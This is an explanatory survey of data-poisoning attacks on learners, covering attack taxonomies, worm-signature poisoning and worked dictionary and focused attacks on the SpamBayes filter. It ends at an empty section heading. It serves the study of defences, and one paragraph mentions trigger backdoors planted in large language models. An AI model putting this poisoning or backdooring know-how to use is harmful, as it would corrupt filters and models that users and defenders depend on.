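# Targeted and indiscriminate poisoning of training data, and how far a poisoned learner can be trusted

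## What does it mean to poison a learner's training data?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system, or learner, through the examples it learns from. A learner derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, so a person who can change the data can change the rules without touching the program. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting samples or modifying existing ones. According to the report, the first known poisoning attack came in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

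In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give two examples from outside the laboratory, both involving data supplied by the public. They count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned language from the people who talked to it and picked up offensive statements, as a case of poisoning. They also describe a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search.

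### Learning from labelled examples

SpamBayes, the spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in the 2008 experiments, learns from a training set of past emails. Each email is labelled "spam" if it is unsolicited or "ham" if it is legitimate. The program uses these labelled emails to build a classifier, a function that takes a new email and returns a label. Learning from labelled samples is called supervised learning.

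A program could achieve high accuracy on its training emails simply by memorising them, so developers hold back some labelled samples, called the test set, and measure accuracy on those. Nelson and colleagues divided their emails into ten parts and used each part once as the test set while the filter trained on the other nine.

The filter can make two kinds of error. In security work the "positive" class is the harmful one, so a false positive is a legitimate email that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Most people seldom open the spam folder, so they may never see a legitimate email that the filter puts there.

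Many learners choose their classifier by solving an optimisation problem, regularised empirical risk minimisation. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write it as

$$f^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f \in \Omega} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) \; + \; \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $X$ is the training set, and each sample $(x, y)$ pairs an input $x$ (the words of an email, say) with its label $y$. $\Omega$ is the family of classifiers the learner can choose from, for instance all the straight lines that could divide two classes of points. The loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ measures how far the output of a candidate $f$ is from the label, and the sum adds up the losses over the whole training set. The last term penalizes complexity, where $\rho(f)$ measures how complicated $f$ is and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. Without the penalty, a flexible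 learner could choose an overly complicated $f$ that fits every quirk of the training samples and does badly on new ones. "Argmin" means the $f$ that makes the total smallest.

A forged email counts the same as a genuine one in this formula's sum, and if the current $f$ fits it badly, shifting $f$ towards it lowers the total. Some learners do not solve exactly this problem (SpamBayes computes a spam score for each word and combines the scores), but they are also open to forged samples.

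### The assumption that an attacker breaks

Making few errors on old emails is useful only if new emails resemble them. Barreno and colleagues use the term "stationarity assumption" for the assumption that the training data and later data come from the same distribution, so each kind of email is as likely to appear in one as in the other. If this holds and the training set is large, the average loss on the training set is a good estimate of the average loss on new data.

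Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, use separate notation for risk and training loss. The risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \neq y$ for a fresh sample from the clean distribution. A learner cannot compute this risk, so it minimises the loss on its training samples instead. After an attack, it fits the clean set $S_c$ together with the poisoned set $S_p$, but the errors that affect the user are still those on clean data. In the paper's model, the attacker tries to maximise the risk, which the researchers estimate on fresh samples that the attacker has not touched. This precaution also matters in practice, because a developer who takes the test set from a poisoned collection will evaluate the classifier partly on the attacker's examples.

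Barreno and colleagues note that real data drift even without an attacker. An attacker makes this worse by choosing the direction of the drift, and gaining access can be very easy. Computer security usually relies on a boundary between a system and the outside world, but Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that training data come from outside that boundary. If a system trains on user data, an attacker may only need to open a user account.

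### Adding, altering and relabelling

Attackers differ in what they can do to a training set. The mildest assumption is that they can only add samples. Steinhardt and colleagues defend it by arguing that systems constantly take in new product reviews, insurance claims and user feedback, whereas an attacker would have to compromise the system to change stored records. An attacker who adds samples may not control everything about them. In their spam experiments, Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any email body but no headers, and assumed that the filter would always train on the attack emails with the label spam.

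An attacker may instead alter the inputs and leave the labels alone. The poison is clean-label if each altered sample still looks correctly labelled to a human inspector. This restricts the attacker, but in some real settings the attacker has no control over the labels anyway. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then assigns the label.

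Label flipping is the reverse case, in which the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the inputs as they were. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a lender's training data so that the resulting model approves the applicant's own loan. The attacker in that study can change only labels, which for a lender's records would mean marking some bad past loans as good, or good ones as bad.

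The most powerful attacker on this scale replaces samples outright. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats clean-label poisoning and label flipping as special cases of replacement. Statisticians made a similar distinction long before machine learning had a security literature. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) contrasts Huber's 1964 contamination model with the newer "strong" model. Huber's adversary adds bad samples without having seen the good ones, while the strong adversary inspects the whole dataset and then replaces a fraction of it with anything. Replacement lets the attacker both add bad samples and remove the good ones that would have counteracted them.

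### The poison budget

If an attacker controls all of the training data, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful. Research therefore concerns attackers who can add or alter only a limited amount of data, called the poison budget. Papers state this budget in different ways, so comparing their headline percentages can be misleading.

Steinhardt and colleagues measure the poison against the clean data. With $n$ clean samples and a budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ samples on top. Suya and colleagues do the same and use 3%, a customary rate in this literature. Kamath's budget, by contrast, is a share of the whole set that the learner receives. The conversion is short. If $\epsilon$ is the poison per clean sample and $\alpha$ the poison as a share of everything, then

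$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Three poisons per 100 clean samples equal 3% of the clean data and 2.9% of the whole set, a difference that hardly matters. Nelson and colleagues call 101 attack emails alongside 10,000 clean ones 1%, and either convention gives that figure after rounding. The difference grows with heavier poisoning. Thirty poisons per 100 clean samples, a level that Steinhardt and colleagues also test, equal 30% of the clean data but 23% of the whole set.

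In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2024) let the attacker add a fixed number of points rather than a percentage of the dataset. A fixed number is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so 100 poisoned points are 1% of 10,000 samples but 0.01% of a million.

### A small worked example

Suppose the task is only to estimate an average. A hundred measurements have a mean of 10, so they sum to 1,000. An attacker adds three more values, each of them 1,000. The sum rises to 4,000, and the mean of the 103 values is

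$$\frac{1{,}000 + 3 \times 1{,}000}{103} \approx 38.8$$

With a budget of 2.9%, the attacker has nearly quadrupled the estimate. The attacker used three values, but a single value can move the mean any distance if it is large enough. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call this dependence on well-behaved data the mean's Achilles heel.

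The median, the middle value when the values are sorted, barely moves if the measurements cluster around 10. Before the attack it lies halfway between the 50th and 51st measurements, and afterwards it is the 52nd. It would move just as little if the attacker had added three values of a billion each.

Both estimates are instances of risk minimisation without the penalty term. The mean is the number $m$ that minimises the sum of squared distances $(v - m)^2$ to the data, and the median minimises the sum of plain distances $|v - m|$. Under the squared loss, a value's pull on the answer grows with its distance, so at $m = 10$ each poisoned value pulls 990 times as hard as a genuine value one unit away. Under the plain loss, every value pulls equally hard. The same poisoned data therefore does very different amounts of harm depending on which loss the defender chooses.

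The median also fails if the attacker supplies half of the values, and even a light attack leaves some error. For bell-shaped data, Kamath gives the median's error, up to constant factors, as $1/\sqrt{n} + \eta$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\eta$ is the poisoned share. Collecting more data shrinks only the first term. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no estimator can eliminate the remaining error. An attacker can take two bell curves with slightly different centres and add different noise to each, so that the two mixtures are identical. Even infinitely many samples would not show which curve was the real one.

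Resisting poisoned data is also harder when each sample has many features, as emails and images do. Taking the median of each feature separately keeps every coordinate nearly right, but the small errors can add up to a total that grows with the square root of the number of features, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 features. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either had this kind of growth in error or needed a running time exponential in the number of features. Two groups then found efficient algorithms that largely avoid both problems. The median's robustness can therefore be extended to data with many features, though it took statisticians decades to find out how.

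### What a user may want from a learner

A learner can be trustworthy in several senses, and an attack may destroy one while leaving another intact. The most familiar is high clean accuracy, which means the classifier gets a large fraction of ordinary inputs right. A user who wants this tolerates some mistakes, whichever inputs they fall on. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that the classic theory of learning from corrupted data considered only adversaries who wanted to raise the overall error rate.

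A person waiting for a particular email or loan decision wants a correct answer on that input, which high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee. On a test set of 10,000 emails, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and no one monitoring that figure would notice. Yet the attacker may have used the entire poison budget to cause that one mistake. Balcan and colleagues explain that such attacks are hard to defend against because the target is unknown, so the learner has to guard practically every input at once.

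When a classifier can't give a correct answer, a user may want a warning not to rely on the answer it gives. Blum and Saless include the ability to detect and report its own uncertainty among the properties of a trustworthy system. SpamBayes does this in a rudimentary way, with a third label, "unsure", for mail whose scores don't clearly indicate either spam or legitimate mail. The theory of classifiers that can abstain predates concern about poisoning. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes their usual form, in which one function predicts the label and another decides whether to output the prediction or abstain. The designer wants few errors among the answers given (low risk) and few refusals (high coverage), and has to trade one against the other.

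A learner that always abstains makes no errors, but it is useless. Nelson and colleagues note that an email filter that marks every message "unsure" saves its user no time. An attacker can exploit this by making a learner abstain. Balcan and colleagues designed learners whose confident predictions are provably correct as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget and the learner can represent the true rule. They concede that an attacker may still be able to lower the learner's confidence on a chosen input, so that the user gets no usable answer for it.

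## How do targeted and indiscriminate attacks differ?

A targeted attack makes a learner fail on one input or a small group of inputs that the attacker has picked, while an indiscriminate attack makes it fail on a broad class of inputs. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses this distinction as one of three axes for classifying attacks on learners.

The influence axis describes what the attacker can do. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits the finished model's mistakes without changing its training, for instance by misspelling the suspicious words in a spam email. The security violation axis describes the kind of harm. An integrity violation lets harmful input through, and an availability violation makes the learner unusable for legitimate input. The specificity axis runs from targeted to indiscriminate attacks.

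The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. Four of these are causative, and those are the poisoning attacks. Barreno and colleagues illustrated them in their 2010 paper with a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail:

| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | The filter lets one particular spam message through | The filter blocks one particular legitimate message |
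| **Indiscriminate** | The filter lets through any one of many versions of a spam message | The filter blocks much of the legitimate mail |

Their example of an integrity attack uses two emails made up of the same words. A filter that looks only at which words an email contains can't distinguish the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The attacker sends the harmless email first, so that the filter learns to treat its words as legitimate, and then sends the pitch. This works only if the filter retrains before the pitch arrives, and it is harder if the pitch contains a word like "Viagra" that strongly indicates spam. In their example of an availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the filter starts to associate those words with spam. Nelson and colleagues carried out both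 targeted and indiscriminate availability attacks against SpamBayes.

An indiscriminate goal can make an attack easier or harder, depending on what the attacker wants. A spammer with a hundred versions of a message needs only one of them to get through, so a broad goal makes the task easier. An attacker who wants to block legitimate mail in general has to cause many errors. Later research on indiscriminate poisoning is mostly about this harder task.

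### The causative game

In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$, such as a type of classifier with a particular loss and penalty.
2. The attacker, who is assumed to know $H$, chooses a procedure $A_T$ for influencing the training data and a procedure $A_E$ for influencing the data that the classifier will meet in use.
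3. A training set $X$ comes from the distribution that $A_T$ produces, and the defender computes the classifier $f = H(X)$.
4. An evaluation set $E$ comes from the distribution that $A_E$ produces. $A_E$ can make use of whatever the attacker knows about $X$ and $f$.
5. The defender pays the total cost $\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$.

With the anagrams, $A_T$ produces the harmless emails and $A_E$ produces the later pitch. The exploratory game is the same but has no $A_T$. An attacker may also have only a limited $A_E$. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could not control the legitimate emails in the evaluation, since other people write those. Any effect on how those emails were classified had to come from the poisoned training data.

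The cost function $C$ is where targeted and indiscriminate attacks differ. An availability attack puts the cost on false positives and an integrity attack puts it on false negatives. An indiscriminate attack spreads the cost over many inputs, while a targeted attack concentrates it on a few. If $y = 1$ means spam and $y = 0$ means legitimate, a simple cost function for an availability attack is

$$C(x, f(x), y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in S,\; y = 0 \text{ and } f(x) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

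where $S$ is the set of inputs the attacker cares about. If $S$ contains every email, the attack is indiscriminate. If $S$ contains a single email, it is targeted. Suppose the poisoned filter blocks exactly one legitimate email in a thousand. An indiscriminate attacker has achieved almost nothing, but a targeted attacker has succeeded completely if that email was the target.

The error rate on clean test data is also a sum of this kind. Each mistake counts as 1, whatever the input, and the total is divided by the number of samples. The error rate is therefore nearly the quantity that an indiscriminate attacker tries to raise.

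$S$ can also be any size in between, and the 2006 paper described specificity as a continuous spectrum. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which fall in the middle. The attacker picks a group of inputs that share certain features, or that lie close together in the model's internal representation, and poisons the training data to target the whole group. The attacker can do this by flipping labels and needs to know little about the model. The amount of poison required is small and grows in proportion to the size of the group.

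### Early attacks on worm detectors

The earliest poisoning attacks were on systems that defended networks against worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. A network can block a worm by searching incoming traffic for the worm's signature, a pattern of bytes. Human analysts wrote signatures too slowly for fast-spreading worms, so researchers built systems that learned signatures from traffic.

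One such system was Autograph (Kim and Karp, 2004). It looks for machines that behave as if infected, particularly those that scan the network for victims, and derives blocking rules from their traffic. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, used this method against the network Autograph was protecting. The attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a resource, and Autograph learns a rule that blocks everyone's requests for that resource. This is a causative availability attack aimed at one resource.

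Polygraph was designed to detect worms that change most of their bytes with every copy. A few bytes have to stay the same for the worm to break into a machine, and Polygraph tries to find these by comparing suspicious traffic with innocent traffic. In *Paragraph*, Polygraph's own designers, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), showed how to poison two of its learners using real worm samples that all carried the correct label.

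Polygraph's conjunction learner builds a signature from every byte string shared by all the suspicious samples, and blocks traffic that contains all of these strings. In a red herring attack, the worm carries extra strings that it doesn't need. Suppose every early copy contains 400 of them, and all 400 end up in the signature. The worm then leaves one out and gets past the filter. Once the learner receives a copy without that string, it removes the string from the signature, and the worm leaves out another. The filter misses every new copy until the learner has collected 400 such samples.

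A simpler version requires no reaction from the attacker. Each copy includes each of $\alpha$ extra strings with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of the strings have appeared in every sample and are part of the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability $p^{\alpha p^s}$, so the expected false negative rate is

$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

With $\alpha = 400$ and $p = 0.995$, the signature still contains about 242 useless strings after 100 samples, and the filter misses 70% of worms. Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. Without red herrings, Polygraph stopped the worm after 4,990 infections, or 0.5%. When the worm dropped its red herrings one at a time, it infected 330,000 machines, or 33%. In the model, every updated signature reached the whole network instantly, which favoured the defender.

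Polygraph's other learner, a naive Bayes classifier, resisted red herrings but not what Newsome and colleagues call a correlated outlier attack. The classifier divides each byte string's frequency in suspicious traffic by its frequency in innocent traffic, multiplies these ratios to get a score, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

Suppose an attacker finds ten strings that occur together in 5% of innocent requests, and puts a random three of them into each copy of the worm. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of innocent requests, a ratio of 6. If the bytes the worm needs appear in one innocent request in 10,000, they contribute a ratio of 10,000, and a copy of the worm scores $10{,}000 \times 6^3$, or about 2.2 million. An innocent request with all ten strings scores $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, because the classifier treats the strings as independent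 evidence even though they always occur together in innocent requests.

Any threshold the operator sets will now either block 5% of legitimate traffic or miss every worm, and collecting more worm samples doesn't help. Whether the attack violates availability or integrity depends on which threshold the operator chooses. Barreno and colleagues list it under availability in their survey of attacks, but an operator who can't tolerate false positives will raise the threshold, and the same poison then causes an integrity violation.

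### How the meaning of "availability" changed

In the 2006 paper, an availability attack is one that causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 version narrowed this to denial of service, "usually via false positives". A year later, Huang and colleagues gave the broad meaning in their list of definitions and the narrow one in their explanation. Vassilev and colleagues now use the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model's performance on all samples.

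The broad meaning is easier to apply outside security. A classifier that sorts photographs into dogs, ships and trucks has no harmful class, so there is no natural way to call a mistake a false positive. An attacker can still lower its accuracy until it is useless.

The difference in meaning affects how researchers label even the oldest attacks. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes the attack that the NIST report counts as the first known poisoning attack. It misleads Polygraph, a system that generates signatures for detecting worms. The worm sends a fake with every copy of itself. The fake shares random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes needed to break into a machine. Polygraph groups similar samples before it derives a signature, and it tends to group each worm with its own fake, so the signature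 describes the decoy strings. One fake per worm makes the suspicious pool 50% noise, and in the experiments this was often enough to prevent a useful signature. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate 80% noise, but they hadn't considered noise designed to mislead it.

As a result, worms get through. This is an integrity violation by the narrow definition, but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an availability attack because the signature generator as a whole has become useless. They put an attack on detectors for industrial control systems, which leaves real attacks undetected, in the same category.

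The NIST report divides poisoning into four categories:

| Category | What the attacker controls | Which inputs go wrong | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Inputs in general | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | A small number of chosen inputs | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and inputs in use | Inputs that contain the trigger | Integrity |
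| Model poisoning | The model's parameters | Depends on the attacker's aim | Either |

Unlike the names of the other attacks, "model poisoning" refers to the attacker's access rather than the attack's effect. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a malicious participant can send a harmful update.

For the other categories, the scheme largely merges two of the original axes, pairing availability with indiscriminate attacks and integrity with attacks on a small set of inputs. This matches most current research, but it doesn't clearly cover cases such as a merchant poisoning a spam filter to block one email to a competitor. That is a targeted availability attack in the older taxonomy, but in the NIST report it would count as targeted poisoning and hence as an integrity violation, even though nothing harmful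 got past the filter.

### Attacks that are hard to classify

Some backdoors are hard to classify. Researchers have built backdoors into large language models that make the model produce nonsense only when the input contains a trigger. The model is useless on triggered inputs, which suggests an availability violation, but it works normally on everything else, and the NIST report lists backdoors under integrity. The attack's specificity is also unclear, because any input can carry the trigger, so the class of affected inputs is enormous, but if the trigger is a random string, an ordinary user will never type it.

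The game is more helpful here than the labels because it separates which inputs make the learner fail from how often those inputs appear. The poison, chosen through $A_T$, makes the learner fail on every triggered input. The frequency of those inputs depends on $A_E$ and on what ordinary users write. If the trigger is a rare string that only the attacker knows, the attacker can cause failures one at a time. If it is the name of a large company, everyone who asks about that company gets nonsense. The two attacks could use the same number of poisoned samples and look identical during training.

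A different ambiguity arises when the attacker's final goal is itself a denial of service. Huang and colleagues describe poisoning a detector that learns the normal variation in a network's traffic and raises an alarm at anything unusual. During training, the attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic along one route, so the detector comes to accept large swings there. The attacker can then flood that route to knock a service offline without triggering an alarm. The poisoning is still an integrity attack, because the detector's error is a false negative. Barreno and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of confusion in 2006 by reserving "attack" for attacks on the learner and using "intrusion" for attacks on the computers it protects.

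The attacker in that study could also increase the extra traffic a little each week while the detector retrained. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the detector missed far more floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% took many weeks but were harder to notice.

### Visible and hidden failures

Users who notice that a learner is failing may lose confidence in it and stop using it. Barreno and colleagues warn that the risks can be even greater if users don't notice. But an attacker can also benefit when users notice the failure. Huang and colleagues point out that a user whose spam filter blocks many legitimate messages is likely to switch it off, and then sees all the spam. The availability attack then has the same result as a very successful integrity attack.

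According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, though by then they may already have trained or deployed the model. Targeted poisoning can escape such monitoring if it affects few enough inputs. If a classifier's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy on 10,000 random test samples typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points through chance alone. An attack that causes errors on every member of a group that makes up 5% of inputs can lower accuracy by almost 5 points, which is easy to detect. If the group makes up 0.1% of inputs, the drop is at most 0.1 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance variation.

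Even a broad failure can be hard to see if it consists of false negatives. A worm detector that misses every worm raises no alarms, so the network looks quiet to its operator. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested checking a retrained detector on a test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them. Such a test could expose a detector that has stopped recognising worms in general. To expose a targeted attack, it would have to include the attacker's chosen input or something very close to it, and the defender usually doesn't know what that input is.

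## How did both kinds of attack work against a spam filter?

SpamBayes suited a poisoning experiment because it relies purely on learning, with no hand-written rules to limit the damage, and because it was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried two attacks on it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The dictionary attack makes the filter block legitimate mail in general, and the focused attack makes it block one email the attacker has chosen. Both are causative availability attacks and differ only in specificity. They exploit how SpamBayes turns word counts into a score.

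### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and header lines. It records only whether a token occurs in an email, ignoring how often and where. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003), developed the scoring method from an earlier proposal by Paul Graham, an author of programming books. The raw spam score of a token $w$ is

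$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S \; + \; N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain $w$. The formula compares the fraction of spam that contains the word with the fraction of ham that contains it. The score is 0.5 for a word equally common in both, 1 for a word found only in spam, and 0 for a word found only in ham.

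A word that has appeared once, in a spam email, would get a raw score of 1 on very thin evidence. Robinson's method therefore smooths the score by mixing it with a neutral value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the word, and $s$ sets the weight of the neutral value $x$. By default $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, so the neutral value counts for as much as one email. A word seen once, in spam, scores 0.75, and a word seen in ten spam emails and no ham scores 0.95.

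To score a new email $E$, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the $n$ tokens it has chosen by Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling the results of independent tests:

$$S(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big), \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln\big(1 - f(w)\big)\Big)$$

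$$I(E) = \frac{1 + S(E) - H(E)}{2}$$

The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. If most tokens score near 1, $S$ is near 1, $H$ is near 0 and the message score $I$ is near 1. If most score near 0, $I$ is near 0. Conflicting evidence puts $I$ in the middle. SpamBayes compares $I$ with two thresholds, which users can change. By default, it labels an email ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if $I$ is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

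Some mail programs move "unsure" messages to a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate email marked "unsure" nearly as bad for the user as one marked spam, so they report both.

### Why correct labels don't help

The attacks depend on what Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption, that the victim will train the filter on emails the attacker sends. In their experiments, these emails are always labeled as spam.

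The assumption holds under several ways of running a filter. If an organisation retrains every week on all the mail it receives, the attacker only has to send some. If users label the training emails by hand, they will correctly mark the attack emails as spam, because the emails are unsolicited. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter misclassifies. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) adds that only the most sophisticated users would have any idea whether a particular spam email might damage the filter. Careful labelling doesn't protect the filter, because the attack works even when its emails are labelled correctly.

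### Rare words move furthest

Take an inbox of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and suppose that the attacker adds 101 emails that all contain a certain word. The number of spam emails rises to 5,101, and the number of spam emails containing the word rises by 101. The effect on the word's raw score depends heavily on how common the word was before:

| Training emails containing the word | Raw score before | Raw score after | Attack emails needed to reach 0.5 |
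|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 | 500 |
| 10 ham, 1 spam | 0.09 | 0.91 | 9 |

Both words were ten times as common in ham as in spam, so they started with the same score. The common word had already appeared in 550 emails, so the attacker's 101 are a modest addition, and the word still counts as evidence of ham. The rare word had appeared in only 11 emails, which the attacker's 101 far outnumber. Smoothing makes almost no difference, because the attack emails also raise $N(w)$ and so reduce the weight of the neutral value. The rare word's smoothed score rises from 0.13 to 0.91.

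A word's spam score is even easier to corrupt if the word never appeared in the training set. SpamBayes ignores such a word before the attack, but gives it a score of 0.995 after training on 101 attack emails that contain it.

SpamBayes classifies an email by its overall score. Suppose a legitimate email contains 20 words like the common one and 10 like the rare one. The attack raises its score from practically 0 to about 0.44, so SpamBayes marks it "unsure". If the email instead contains 10 common words and 20 rare ones, its score after the attack is above 0.99, and it goes to the spam folder.

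Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, traces this weakness to the rule that only the words present in an email affect its score. A rare word's score therefore depends on few training emails, which an attacker's emails can easily outweigh. But a rare word is also less likely to appear in the victim's future mail, so an attacker who doesn't know which rare words will appear has to include a great many of them.

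### One attack under two kinds of knowledge

Nelson and colleagues derive both attacks from a single optimisation problem. The attacker sends one email $a$, and the victim trains on it before a legitimate email $m$ arrives. The attacker may have some idea of what $m$ will contain, which the researchers represent as $p$, a list giving each word's probability of appearing in it. The attacker then looks for

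$$\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\big[I_a(m)\big]$$

where $I_a(m)$ is the message score of $m$ after the filter has trained on $a$.

The problem is easy to solve because words don't interact. Adding a word to the attack email raises that word's score and leaves the scores of all other words unchanged. According to Nelson and colleagues, a higher word score never lowers the score of a message that contains the word, so adding a word can only help the attacker.

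If the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, every word is equally likely to appear in it, so the best attack email would contain every possible word. No one can write such an email, but the dictionary attack approximates it by using a dictionary of the victim's language.

If the attacker knows exactly which words the target email will contain, $p$ is 1 for those words and 0 for all others. An email containing every possible word would still be optimal, but one containing only the target's words is equally effective and much shorter. The focused attack uses this shorter email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who tries to stop a client from receiving rival bids by sending the client spam that mentions the rival companies, their products and their employees. The words in a bid are easier to guess if bids follow a common template.

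Nelson's later analysis found that these attacks are only nearly optimal. Since SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, a word whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.65 enters the calculation as weak evidence of spam and can dilute stronger evidence. A word's score can also fall when the attacker includes it, but with the default settings this requires at least seven times as much spam as ham in the training set, a ratio that none of the experiments came near.

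### What the dictionary attack did

The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages, made up of emails that became public as evidence in the trial over the energy company Enron, with spam added. Nelson and colleagues drew inboxes of 10,000 emails from it, half of them spam, and added attack emails that each contained an entire word list. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words from the spelling checker Aspell. Another was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack, in which the attack emails contain every possible token.

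With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the inbox, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. Nelson later reran the experiment with an additional, shorter list:

| Word list | Ham misclassified at 1% |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% |

By using words that people commonly write, an attacker could do as much damage with the short Usenet list as with a dictionary four times its length. People's emails contain slang, misspellings and other strings that no dictionary lists. Nelson counted about 26,600 words that the longer Usenet list shares with the email collection, compared with 16,100 for Aspell.

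Barreno and colleagues broke the errors down by type in their 2010 paper, using inboxes of about 1,000 emails. Without an attack, the filter labelled 97% of ham correctly. With 1% contamination from the Usenet list, it labelled 47% of ham correctly, 24% as spam and 29% as "unsure". It also caught 99% of spam, up from 80%, because so many words counted against an email. The 53% error rate on ham is well above the 37% in the larger inboxes. The reason isn't clear, since Nelson found that inbox size made little difference between 2,000 and 10,000 emails.

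The 1% figure looks small only because it counts messages, a caveat that Nelson and colleagues give themselves. An attack email that contains a whole dictionary is very long. With 204 attack emails, 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original inbox, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. Those figures imply that an ordinary email had about 290 tokens and that each Aspell email was some 340 times as long. The scoring formula doesn't penalize this length, because SpamBayes counts emails rather than words.

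Leaving emails of more than 5,000 tokens out of the training set would make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out. This limit would exclude fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the collection that Nelson used. However, he notes that the collection's editors had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker can split the dictionary across several shorter emails. To stay under the limit, the attacker would have to divide the longer Usenet list into 18 parts. Giving every word its 101 appearances would then take about 1,800 emails, or 18% of the inbox instead of 1%.

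*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) lists BogoFilter, the spam filter in the Thunderbird mail program and the learning component of SpamAssassin as using the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes, though they divide emails into tokens differently. The attacks' effect on each filter would depend on how much the learned score contributes to its final decision. The damage might be slight in SpamAssassin, which also uses hand-written rules.

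Nelson also reproduces some suspicious emails that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. Several consist of strings of unusual words, with no advertisement. One has the subject line "commodious delouse corpsman". He thinks they may have been attempts at poisoning, but he saw no sign that they were sent in the numbers an attack on a large commercial filter would require.

### What the focused attack did

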